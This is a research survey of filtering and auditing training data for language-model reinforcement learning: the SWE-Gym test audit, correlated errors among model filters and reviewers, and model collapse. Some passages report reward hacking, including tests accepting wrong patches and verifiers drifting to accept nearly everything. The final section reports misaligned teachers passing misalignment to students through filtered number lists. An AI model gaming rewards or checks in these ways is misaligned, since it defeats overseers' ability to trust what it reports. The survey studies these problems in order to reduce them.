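Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out what a filter needs in order to help. They considered a model that learns to sort inputs into two classes from labels written by another model. Let $p$ be the share of wrong labels, $\phi$ the probability that the filter keeps a correctly labelled sample, and $\psi$ the probability that it keeps a wrongly labelled one. After filtering, correct labels outnumber wrong ones if

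$$(1-p)\,\phi > p\,\psi$$

which is the same as

$$p < p_* = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

Feng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the trained model becomes as accurate as possible if $p$ is below $p_*$ and learns the exact opposite of the right classes if $p$ is above $p_*$.

Without a filter, $\phi$ and $\psi$ are both 1, so the limit is 50% wrong labels. The filter in the example of 10,000 samples keeps 90% of the good samples and 20% of the bad ones, which raises the limit to 1 / (1 + 0.2/0.9), or about 82%. Only 10% of those samples were bad, which is below both limits, so the theorem predicts the same final accuracy with or without the filter. Like the "rate, not fate" result, this prediction applies to unlimited training. In simulations with limited data, better filters produced better models. With a weak filter, training on about 10,000 selected samples worked better than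 training on more of them.

The quantity $p_*$ depends on how well the filter separates good samples from bad ones, which is different from how well it performs the task. Feng and colleagues showed the difference with news summaries. They trained Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a dataset and had it write summaries for all the articles. They then selected some of these summaries in different ways and trained Llama 2 on them:

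- An ideal filter kept the summaries closest to the human-written ones. This worked best. With an eighth of the summaries, the resulting model did better than one trained on the full set of human summaries.
- Llama 2 kept the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability. The resulting model was better than the one that had written the summaries.
- Llama 3, which wrote better summaries than Llama 2 after training on the task, also kept those to which it assigned the highest probability. This worked about as well as choosing at random.

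The measured values of $p_*$ predicted this order. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 selected summaries that were easy to learn from, while Llama 3's selections were less related to the quality of Llama 2's writing. The experiment shows that a stronger model can be a worse filter, but it doesn't directly test the usual filter in RLVR. Llama 3 only rated how probable each text was, without solving a problem and comparing the result with an answer key. The trained model also imitated the selected texts rather than learning from rewards.

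A developer can measure $p_*$ before training by hand-checking a random set of samples and counting how many good and bad ones the filter keeps. But $p_*$ depends only on those two rates, so it doesn't show whether the lost samples were mostly hard.

Weak models have been useful filters. *Data Filtering Networks* (2023) found that a model more accurate at recognising images could select worse training data than a less accurate one. *Superfiltering* (2024) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to choose training examples for much larger Llama 2 models.

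More recent tests also show that a filter doesn't always need to be a strong model. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) filtered image-caption pairs with a small model, and the data were as good as those selected by a larger, more accurate model from OpenAI. Within a single training run, however, checkpoints that performed better also filtered better. Strength may therefore be a useful guide to how well a model filters when the candidates are otherwise alike, but a poor one when they learned from different data.

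*Trust Functions* (2026) used a filter to decide which of a weak model's labels to trust. In several tests, strong models trained on the selected labels did as well as or better than models trained on correct labels, although some selected labels were wrong. This may be partly because the filter changed the difficulty of the data. Among chess puzzles labelled by a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it favoured the easier ones. Favouring easier examples can help a model early in training, but it also removes the hard cases that a stronger model would need later.

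### When filtering answers gave no gain

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested many ways of preparing data for supervised training, in which a model imitates written solutions. For mathematics, they generated 63,200 solutions with DeepSeek-R1, applied a filter, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of those that remained. The trained model averaged 64.8 on three mathematics benchmarks when the solutions were selected at random, 61.4 when a GPT model checked them, and 65.6 when all 63,200 were used without a filter. The standard errors were about one point, so the GPT check probably did some harm. In code and science, too, none of the filters clearly beat using all the solutions.

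Filtering the questions worked better. For code, Guha and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the difficulty of each question and kept the hardest. For mathematics, they kept the questions to which a language model gave the longest responses, and stronger models usually did this better than weaker ones. Compared with random selection, average scores rose by about 6% for code and 4% for mathematics. Because these filters selected for difficulty instead of checking for errors, they favoured the kind of problem that a solving filter tends to remove.

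Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) also found in *Hint Tuning* that keeping only correct solutions lowered scores. They trained a model on 1,000 solutions of varying length, of which 421 reached the right answer. Training on all 1,000 gave 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, another mathematics contest. Training on only the 421 correct ones gave 43.3% and 33.3%. Fan and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of long attempts at hard problems, which can contain useful steps even if the final answer is wrong. But the filtered set was also less than half the size, which may have lowered the scores too. The scores are also noisy, since changing only the words that marked the parts of a solution raised one score by 6.6 points and lowered the other by 10.

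Wrong answer keys could still do harm in reinforcement learning, despite both results. A model that imitates a long solution can learn from many sound steps before a final mistake, but a wrong key in GRPO can discourage every step of a correct attempt.

### What repeated filtering does

Errors can build up if a developer uses a filter repeatedly. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a cycle in which a model generates data, a filter removes some of it, and the model trains on the rest. Repeated training on its own unfiltered outputs can make a model steadily worse, which is called model collapse. Filtering the outputs moves the model towards what the filter accepts.

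Suppose a model is estimating a number whose true value is 10, but the filter favours answers near 11. If each round halves the model's distance from 11, a model that starts at 8 moves to 9.5, 10.25, 10.63 and 10.81. Its error falls from 2 to 0.25 over the first two rounds, then rises towards 1, so a developer who stopped checking after the second round would think the filter was working well.

Yi and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear regression, a method that fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the data. If $\hat{\theta}^k$ is the model's estimate after $k$ rounds and $\theta_c$ is the centre of the range the filter considers plausible, then

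$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat{\theta}^k - \theta_c\|^2 \leq \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat{\theta}^0 - \theta_c\|^2 + \text{noise}$$

where $\rho$ is less than 1, so the influence of the starting point shrinks with every round. The noise disappears if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. The model therefore ends at the filter's centre, whether or not that is the truth. A stricter filter gets it there faster but does not change the destination.

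The early improvement comes from removing random errors, and this benefit can outweigh a small bias at first. Yi and colleagues saw this when they trained a model to generate handwritten digits, first on 500 real images and then on its own outputs, keeping the 10% of each digit that the filter rated most realistic. On a measure of image quality where lower is better, the best model reached 21.2 after 40 rounds, compared with 17.6 for a model trained on 60,000 real images. Filters trained on more real images led to larger improvements, while weaker filters led to an early plateau or a decline. Strength helped here because it came from training on more of the data that the model was supposed to imitate.

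A biased filter can also reduce variety. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, analysed a model that learns the mean and spread of its data. In each round, the filter keeps the new samples closest to a fixed target. Even when the developer keeps the original data and all earlier samples, the spread shrinks towards zero and the mean moves to the target. This happens because every round adds more samples of the type the filter prefers, until the original data are a tiny part of the total. Without this selection, keeping the old data would prevent the collapse. The proof assumes bell-shaped data and a model that starts near enough to the target.

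Most RLVR pipelines filter a fixed set of problems once, so they don't face this cycle directly. The risk is greater when each generation of models writes or selects the problems for the next. If the filter always favors problems it can solve in familiar ways, unusual ones may gradually disappear, even if all the remaining answers are correct. Qiao and colleagues reduced the loss of variety by scoring samples against a reference that combined information from several institutions, such as hospitals, without sharing their raw data.

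## Do models trained on audited tasks perform better?

Keeping only correct answers brought no gain in *OpenThoughts* or *Hint Tuning*, where models imitated written solutions. For reinforcement learning, the most careful test of whether checked labels produce a better model uses SWE-Gym. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) introduced this set of 2,438 programming tasks from 11 Python projects. In each task, the model reads an issue, which reports a bug or a missing feature, and writes a patch, which changes the project's code to resolve the issue. The patch earns the reward if it passes hidden tests from the project's own fix. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published an audit of these tests and compared models trained on the original and audited tasks.

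### How the audit worked

After removing duplicate, broken and misleading tasks, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol look for false negatives in 2,001 tasks.

1. Both models rated every assertion, meaning every single check in the tests that a fix has to turn from failing to passing. They saw the issue, the tests, the project's own fix and related code, but not how often any model had solved the task. If neither model thought that an assertion might reject a correct patch, the task passed the audit.
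2. If either model flagged an assertion, each model wrote an alternative fix. It followed the issue but differed from the project's fix in the detail that the assertion checks. The model then ran the tests on it.
3. The flag counted as an error only if the tests rejected an alternative fix that its author considered a reasonable reading of the issue.
4. If the ratings disagreed or were unsure, each model reviewed the other's fix and the two debated once. This happened on 374 tasks and cleared 171 of them.

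The audit found that 1,091 tasks (55%) had at least one such error. About half of these involved behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth.

Running the tests proves that they depend on the disputed detail, but a model still has to judge whether a correct fix may differ in that detail. In most cases, only the model that wrote the fix made that judgement. However, in 810 of the 1,091 tasks, the two models' separately written fixes failed the same test, so one model's unusual interpretation of the task is less likely to explain the failure.

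Zhang and colleagues tried to repair faulty tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue. This worked in 184 of 588 attempts, and they removed the other faulty tasks. The remaining 1,087 tasks form SWE-Gym-Verified.

The repairs also provide a check on the verdicts. One issue in moto, a library that simulates Amazon's cloud services, asks for a certain error but doesn't give its message, which the hidden test requires word for word. The model they later trained solved this task in none of eight attempts. After they added one sentence with the message, it succeeded in seven. Across 154 repaired tasks, successes rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight attempts. On unchanged tasks that they measured again, the average stayed the same.

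### How reliable are the verdicts?

The two models largely agreed on which tasks had a suspicious assertion, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Since two models can share a misconception, two of the researchers also labelled a random sample of assertions without using AI or seeing the models' verdicts. For each assertion, they decided whether the issue or the existing code settles what it checks.

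For 33 of 45 flagged assertions, both people agreed with the audit that nothing settles the assertion. Both agreed with it on all 8 assertions from tasks that the untrained model never solved, but on only 25 of 37 from tasks it sometimes solved. Among 30 assertions that the audit did not flag, one person found three errors and the other found one. The audit also seems to miss few faulty tasks. Zhang and colleagues randomly chose 79 cleared tasks and put them through the full procedure, which found errors in two. The models disputed one of those two.

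The audit is therefore less reliable on tasks that the model sometimes solves, which are also the ones that matter most for training. Perhaps a third of the audit's verdicts on these tasks are wrong.

A cheaper audit might work almost as well. The full audit cost at least $1.30 per task, but Claude's initial rating alone matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks, and GPT's on 95%. These figures are somewhat inflated because tasks that both models rated as sound passed without further checks. Nobody has yet trained a model on tasks selected using only one model's initial rating.

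### Why a pass-rate filter misses the errors that matter

Zhang and colleagues drew 512 original tasks for training and had Qwen3.5-9B attempt each one eight times before training. The model never solved 77 of them and solved the other 435 at least once. According to the audit, the tests reject correct fixes in 74% of the tasks it never solved and 20% of the rest. If only errors that both auditing models upheld are counted, the shares are 68% and 13%. Human annotators' labels from an earlier study show a similar contrast, 61% against 21%, in the larger pool from which the 512 tasks came.

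A task that is never solved is thus more likely to be faulty than merely hard, so dropping such tasks seems an easy way to clean the data. GURU, for example, excludes tasks that a stronger model failed. But GRPO learns from a group of attempts at a task only if their rewards differ. In the three training runs on these tasks, 2,365 of the 3,840 groups had unequal rewards.

| Tasks in the original set | Number of tasks | Groups with unequal rewards |
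|---|---|---|
| Never solved, tests reject correct fixes | 57 (11.1%) | 21 (0.9%) |
| Sometimes solved, tests reject correct fixes | 85 (16.6%) | 461 (19.5%) |
| All others | 370 (72.3%) | 1,883 (79.6%) |

Dropping every never-solved task would remove 57 of the 142 faulty tasks, but only 21 of the 482 groups through which faulty tasks affect the model. In the other 461 groups, some patches happened to satisfy the unstated requirement and others didn't. If a quarter of attempts satisfy it by luck, a group of eight contains both passes and failures 90% of the time. A filter based only on pass rates can't separate such a task from a sound one of medium difficulty.

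One of these tasks, from the data library pandas, is to add a warning when users pass JSON text directly to a function. The issue doesn't specify the wording, but the hidden test requires the project's own, including "To read from a literal string, wrap it in a 'StringIO' object." In one group, all eight patches added a warning. Two used the required wording and earned the reward, while four others failed only because of their wording. Training therefore favoured the two over the four, although all six met the requirements in the issue. The model may have seen the sentence in later versions of pandas during pretraining, in which case the reward favours memory over programming skill.

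Only some groups on a faulty task contain a patch that the tests wrongly rejected. Zhang and colleagues removed the flagged assertions from 20 sometimes-solved tasks where this was possible, then reran the tests on the patches that had received no reward. Of these patches, 30% now passed, and 26 of the 49 groups with unequal rewards contained at least one that did. If these tasks are typical, about a tenth of the groups that trained the model included a wrongly rejected patch, rather than a fifth.

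Never-solved tasks contribute few groups, and those can also mislead the model. Another moto issue is a request to split long results from one function into pages, but the tests also require this for a second function not mentioned in the issue. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 failed only the test for the second function. The only patch that changed the second function was also the only one rewarded, so the model learned to do more than the issue required.

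### The training experiment

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks, with three random seeds for each:

- The original set contained the 77 never-solved and 435 sometimes-solved tasks described above.
- The audited set came from SWE-Gym-Verified and had the same numbers of never-solved and sometimes-solved tasks. It shared 314 tasks with the original set.
- The pass-rate-filtered set replaced the 77 never-solved tasks in the original set with sometimes-solved ones.
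- The last set was the audited set with extra tests to catch wrong patches.

Each run lasted 80 steps, or two and a half passes through the data. The researchers kept the checkpoint that did best on 100 separate tasks and tested it on 397 other tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 638 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Neither benchmark shares a project with the training data, and both use tests, not a judge, for scoring.

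| Training set | SWE-bench Verified (%) | SWE-bench Pro (%) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 57.2 | 53.8 | |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 | 1.4 |
| Pass-rate-filtered | 61.3 | 51.4 | 0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 | 3.9 |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6 | 57.3 | 4.5 |

Models trained on the audited tasks scored an average of 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than models trained on the original tasks. With only three runs per set, chance could explain part of the difference. On each benchmark, the best run on original tasks scored higher than the worst run on audited ones. But when the two benchmarks are averaged, every audited run gained more than every original run: 5.1, 2.8 and 4.0 points against 0.4, 2.3 and 1.5. If the two sets were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in 20.

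Choosing the best checkpoint also hid some of the difference. On the 100 separate tasks, the model trained on original tasks peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by the end, while the one trained on audited tasks finished at 53.0%. A developer who always used the last checkpoint would probably lose more from faulty labels than the main results suggest.

The evidence that a pass-rate filter doesn't help is weaker. One of the filter's three runs ended 5.7 points below the untrained model on SWE-bench Pro. Without that run, the filter's average gain would be 2.3 points, more than the original set's 1.4. The original set was also unusually hard to improve with this filter, because the researchers had limited never-solved tasks to 15% of it, compared with 54% in the pool. In a set where half the tasks produce no training signal, dropping them would save a lot of computation, even if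 the more harmful errors remained.

It is also unclear which part of the audit helped. The audited set had fewer tasks that reject correct fixes, but its never-solved tasks were also more useful, because a correct patch could earn the reward. These tasks supplied 6.9% of the groups with unequal rewards, compared with 2.6% in the original set. The total number of such groups can't explain the improvement, since the pass-rate-filtered set had the most. Because only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had repaired issues, the experiment mainly tests replacing faulty tasks and provides little evidence on whether repairing them is better.

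The benchmarks also contain faulty tests, although *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), the version used here, repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks. Zhang and colleagues assume that the remaining errors affect all training sets alike. If a model trained on faulty tests had learned to guess unstated requirements, it would score higher on benchmark tests with similar faults. This bias would make the audited set look worse than it is, so it wouldn't explain the gain.

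A larger limitation is that all the runs used the same model, training method and source of tasks. For a similar project, two to three points over the original set is a reasonable estimate of the gain, but the gain could be quite different with a larger model or a longer run.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

Zhang and colleagues also looked for false positives by having both auditing models label 1,854 patches that had passed the tests of audited tasks. They counted a patch as wrong only if both models rejected it and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. By this standard, 26% were wrong and another 37% were undecided, so the true share could be considerably higher. The confirmed share was between 19% and 36% at every pass rate, so easy tasks were affected too. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) judged only about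 5 to 7% of the checked patches in two other training collections to be wrong fixes.

The extra tests in the fourth training set came from these scripts. They covered 143 of the 512 tasks and caught a quarter of the false positives in a sample of patches from training. Compared with training on the audited set alone, scores changed by −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and +1.1 points on SWE-bench Pro, well within the variation between runs. The model might still have written fewer wrong patches without scoring higher, because the benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches.

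However, there is little sign of that in training. Patches from a model that had never trained with the new tests passed them nearly as often as patches from the model that had. The rate of false positives also stayed steady, with the new tests rejecting about 19% of passing patches on the 143 tasks throughout training. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, by contrast, some verifiers came to accept almost everything. The wrong patches in SWE-Gym may have too little in common for the model to learn one trick that works on many tasks.

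Stronger tests did help in a larger experiment. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 4,889 tasks from three other collections, whose tests had all accepted a plausible but wrong patch. Qwen3.8-27B rewrote the tests to be stricter, and a program checked that the project's own fix still passed and the unfixed code still failed. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-4B on the same tasks with either the old or the new tests. It reached 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps with the new tests, compared with a best score of 55.5% in 350 steps with the old ones.

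Because the tasks were identical, differences in topic or difficulty can't explain the gap. Each condition had only one run, but the 3.6-point gap is larger than the roughly 2-point difference Liu and colleagues report between repeated runs of one recipe. The result doesn't contradict the null result on SWE-Gym. In the larger experiment, every task had weak tests and nearly all got stricter ones, compared with about a quarter of the tasks in the smaller one. The stricter tests could also check that a fix was complete, while the extra SWE-Gym tests only checked that a patch didn't break existing behaviour.

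### Audits of other collections

Liu and colleagues had found the weak tests in their own audit. Of 21,099 tasks, 17,861 passed the usual check against the project's fix and the unfixed code. For each of these, Qwen3.8-27B wrote plausible but wrong patches and correct patches that differed from the project's fix, then scored both with the program that computes the training reward. The tests accepted a wrong patch in 30% of tasks and rejected a correct one in 18%. In another 7%, the tests were reasonable but the issue left out something they required, and the model rewrote the issue.

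Together, the last two groups make up about a quarter of the tasks, far less than the 55% in SWE-Gym. The two studies examined different collections and also used different methods. Zhang and colleagues used two stronger models and examined every assertion, while Liu and colleagues gave each task one verdict and stopped at the first fault.

At all five points of comparison, a model trained on the 7,500 tasks left after the audit scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than one trained on 7,500 other tasks that had passed the usual check. But the audit had rejected about nine in ten of those other tasks. The experiment therefore compares good tasks with mostly bad ones, whereas a developer who skips the audit would train on a mixture. The two sets were also not matched for difficulty.

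The finished models provide weaker evidence for the audit. Qwen3.5-4B scored 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified after training on one unaudited collection, and 65.0% after training on the audited tasks from all three collections. On the second version of SWE-bench Pro, it scored 60.5% without the audit and 59.7% with it. The benefit therefore appeared only on SWE-bench Verified, which the researchers had used to choose checkpoints. Other settings also changed between the two runs, so these results don't show that the audit failed.

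*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, reports a simpler filter. A Qwen model explores each task's code and decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Compared with human labels, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 100) was 91 for clarity and 81 for the match between instructions and tests. The filter is therefore weaker at detecting unfair tests, which matters more than detecting unclear instructions.

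As in SWE-Gym, tasks that were never solved were much more often low quality. Training another Qwen model on the filtered tasks improved its performance on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. The team presents these results as training curves without repeated runs.

The results of all three studies agree in direction, but only Zhang and colleagues matched their main training sets for both size and difficulty and repeated each run. Of the three, only their study used auditing models from different families than the trained model. Developers have begun to use similar checks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pool of training tasks that included SWE-Gym, where agents wrote and ran alternative solutions to show that a test was rejecting valid behaviour.

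### Why training reward can't rank datasets

In the SWE-Gym experiment, the pass-rate-filtered set had the highest average training reward, 60.6%, but the smallest average gain on the benchmarks. A developer who chose between the datasets by training reward would therefore have chosen the wrong one. The average reward was 57.8% on the audited set and 52.1% on the original set.

Tests that reject correct patches lower training reward however good the model becomes, and tests that accept wrong patches raise it. When Zhang and colleagues added their extra tests, reward on the affected tasks fell by about 13 points. Grading the other model's patches with the same tests lowered its reward by about as much, so the drop came almost entirely from stricter grading.

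In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the model trained with the stricter tests did better on SWE-bench Verified than the model trained with the old tests, but had a lower success rate on its own tasks. By step 250, it had solved 29.0% of its tasks in all eight attempts, compared with 40.9% for the other model.

Average training reward can also change little while a model gets worse within a single run. Liu and colleagues stopped training on a task once all eight attempts succeeded, and counted it as solved in the average reward from then on. Between steps 250 and 450, the 4-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell by 8.6 points, while its average reward fell only from 0.636 to 0.614. The model had begun to forget tasks it no longer trained on. On a sample of tasks dropped by step 350, its actual reward fell from about 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500. A 9-billion-parameter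 model trained in the same way showed almost no such loss.

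## What does a filter from the same family miss?

Zhang and colleagues had Claude and GPT audit the tasks for a Qwen model, but many developers use a filter that is related to the model they train. Liu and colleagues, for example, used one Qwen model to audit tasks for another. The argument against this has three steps:

1. A filter removes only the errors it recognises.
2. Related models tend to make the same errors.
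3. A related filter therefore leaves in the errors that the trained model already favours.

Counting such errors understates their harm. Suppose 1,000 problems have wrong answer keys. In 200 of them, the key matches a mistake the trained model often makes, so training rewards that mistake. In the other 800, the model never gives the answer in the key, so it learns nothing from them. An unrelated filter misses 10% of both kinds, leaving 20 harmful keys and 80 harmless ones. A related filter misses 30% of the harmful keys and 5% of the harmless ones, leaving 60 and 40. Both filters miss 100 wrong keys, but the related one leaves three times as many harmful ones.

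The first step of the argument isn't quite true of a filter that solves each problem itself and compares its answer with the key. Suppose the right answer is 12 but the key lists 15. If the filter answers 9, it is wrong too, but it still removes the problem because its answer doesn't match the key. It keeps the problem only if it also answers 15. The argument therefore depends on whether related models give the same wrong answers, not just on whether they fail on the same questions.

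### How to measure shared errors

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the formula

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

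where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. A value of 0 means that they agree no more than independent models would.

For example, suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64 questions and both wrong on 4. They would choose the same wrong option on a third of those 4, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If both are actually right on 72 questions and both wrong on 12, and they give the same wrong answer to 9 of the 12, then $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.81 and $\kappa$ is 0.157 / 0.347, or about 0.45.

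If their wrong answers had differed on all 12 questions, $\kappa$ would be only 0.19. An older measure, error consistency, uses only whether each model is right or wrong, so it gives 0.5 in both cases. The full version of Goel and colleagues' measure also replaces each model's single answer with the probabilities it assigns to the options. Two models that split their probability almost evenly between the same two options then count as similar, even if their top answers differ.

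Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, divided into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model with others in its group from different developers, and found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend. So although a strong filter from another developer makes fewer mistakes than a weak one, its mistakes may still match the trained model's. This applies best when the filter and the trained model are about equally strong, because the study didn't compare strong models with weak ones.

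### How much does a different family help?

Related models share more errors than unrelated ones, but unrelated models share many too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. Having the same developer added about 2 percentage points. Among 349 models on another, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. There, having the same developer added about 7 points and sharing an architecture about 8.

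A developer also can't always tell which models are related. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them.

The more recent measurements also find only a modest benefit from changing families. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that nine such models are worth is

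$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

Correlations were only 0.047 higher between models from the same family than between models from different families, although there were only two same-family pairs. The three highest correlations were all between models from different families, including Claude with Gemini and Claude with GPT-4o. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent models would almost never all be wrong together. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the label chosen by most human annotators was counted as correct. But even on sentences where people largely agreed, the nine models were worth fewer than three independent votes.

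Agreement between two strong filters is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. This applies to the Claude and GPT auditors of SWE-Gym and to the two models that AM-Thinking-v1 used to replace answer keys. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude sometimes gave the same wrong answers to difficult science questions with high confidence. The test was exploratory, with only 46 questions, and flaws in the questions could explain some of the overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. That figure probably overstates shared misconceptions, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

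Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may help so little. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance. Suppose the trained model and the filter each accept 20% of false claims. If they come from the same family and have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. A filter from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers this to 8.2%. A filter from the same family that makes half as many errors, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to 6.3%. In this example, halving the filter's errors reduces the overlap more than switching to another family does.

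The two correlations come from Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 open models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from each model's internal activations whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of probe, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they didn't. With another type, the figures were 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a specific pair's errors is far more informative than knowing the models' families. However, two models that are both wrong about a true-or-false claim give the same wrong answer, while in mathematics they can give different wrong answers, which would let the filter catch the error.

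### Do related models accept each other's mistakes?

The closest test of the third step is *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 37 models and nine benchmarks. A model acting as the checker was given a problem and a proposed solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. The checker's gain is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the solutions the checker accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points.

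The gain was largest when the checker and the solver came from different families, and smallest when a model checked its own solutions. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Checkers also accepted more wrong solutions from other families when the text resembled their own output. These results support the argument more clearly than the error correlations do. They may understate the effect, because Lu and colleagues counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as different families.

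Reinforcement learning seemed to make the problem worse. Qwen models trained this way answered more questions correctly but also accepted more of their own wrong solutions. This may be a risk for pipelines like the one in *Magistral*, where a model trained by reinforcement learning re-graded the problems for later training. But the checkers in this study read complete solutions, and some of their bias may come from recognising familiar reasoning. A filter that sees only the question has no solution to recognise, though it can still make the same mistake independently.

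Goel and colleagues tested how similarity between models affects training, but they used one model to label the training data rather than filter it. They trained small models on 15 language tasks, had them label new examples, and then trained larger models on those labels. This raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small models' 79.2%. Training on correct labels gave 86.3%.

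The larger model gained more on tasks where its mistakes had initially differed from those of the labelling model. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the difference in accuracy between the two models. One likely reason is that the larger model could then learn something new from the labels. The labelling model correctly answered some test questions that a larger model trained on correct labels got wrong. The larger model trained on the labelling model's labels got 42% of these questions right. Goel and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational, because they could not make two models less similar without also changing the models' abilities.

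### When one model reviews another's reasoning

In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) compared a reviewer from the same family with reviewers from other families. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that most people or leading experts had chosen a certain option. One model answered and gave its reasoning, then a second model, the reviewer, read this and gave the final answer. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers for each type of cue.

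| Model or pair | Majority | Experts | Distraction | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B alone | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, then Qwen2.5-72B | 83.5 | 74.0 | 92.7 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, then GPT-4o | 88.7 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, then MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 90.5 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, then GLM-5 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, then DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5 | 58.5 | 79.0 | 69.0 |
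| Qwen2.5-72B, then Kimi K2.5 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 |

With GPT-4o as the reviewer, accuracy was higher than for the Qwen pair on three of the four cues. But the Qwen pair started from a much smaller model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model family. Each figure also comes from only 200 questions, which gives a standard error of about three points at 74%, so the rise from 66.5% to 74.0% could be partly chance.

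The other four reviewers also came from different families, but all did worse than the Qwen pair on the majority and expert cues. Answering alone, Kimi K2.5 scored 87.5% on the majority cue, the highest of all the models. After reading Qwen's reasoning, it scored 40.0%, less than half of what either model scored alone. A model can therefore come from a different family and score well when answering alone, but still be a poor reviewer. This is another reason to hide the existing answer and solution from the filter.

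### Traits that pass through clean data

Some filters also write data, for example when they repair answer keys or rewrite unclear questions. A model trained on this text may pick up more than its content. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait of its teacher from data that show no visible trace of it. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 with a simple design:

1. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as owls.
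2. The teacher continued lists of random numbers.
3. A program removed every output that contained anything except numbers in the right format.
4. A student, starting from the same model as the teacher but without the instruction, trained on the remaining lists.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students of the owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 points more often than before. Misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with negative associations.

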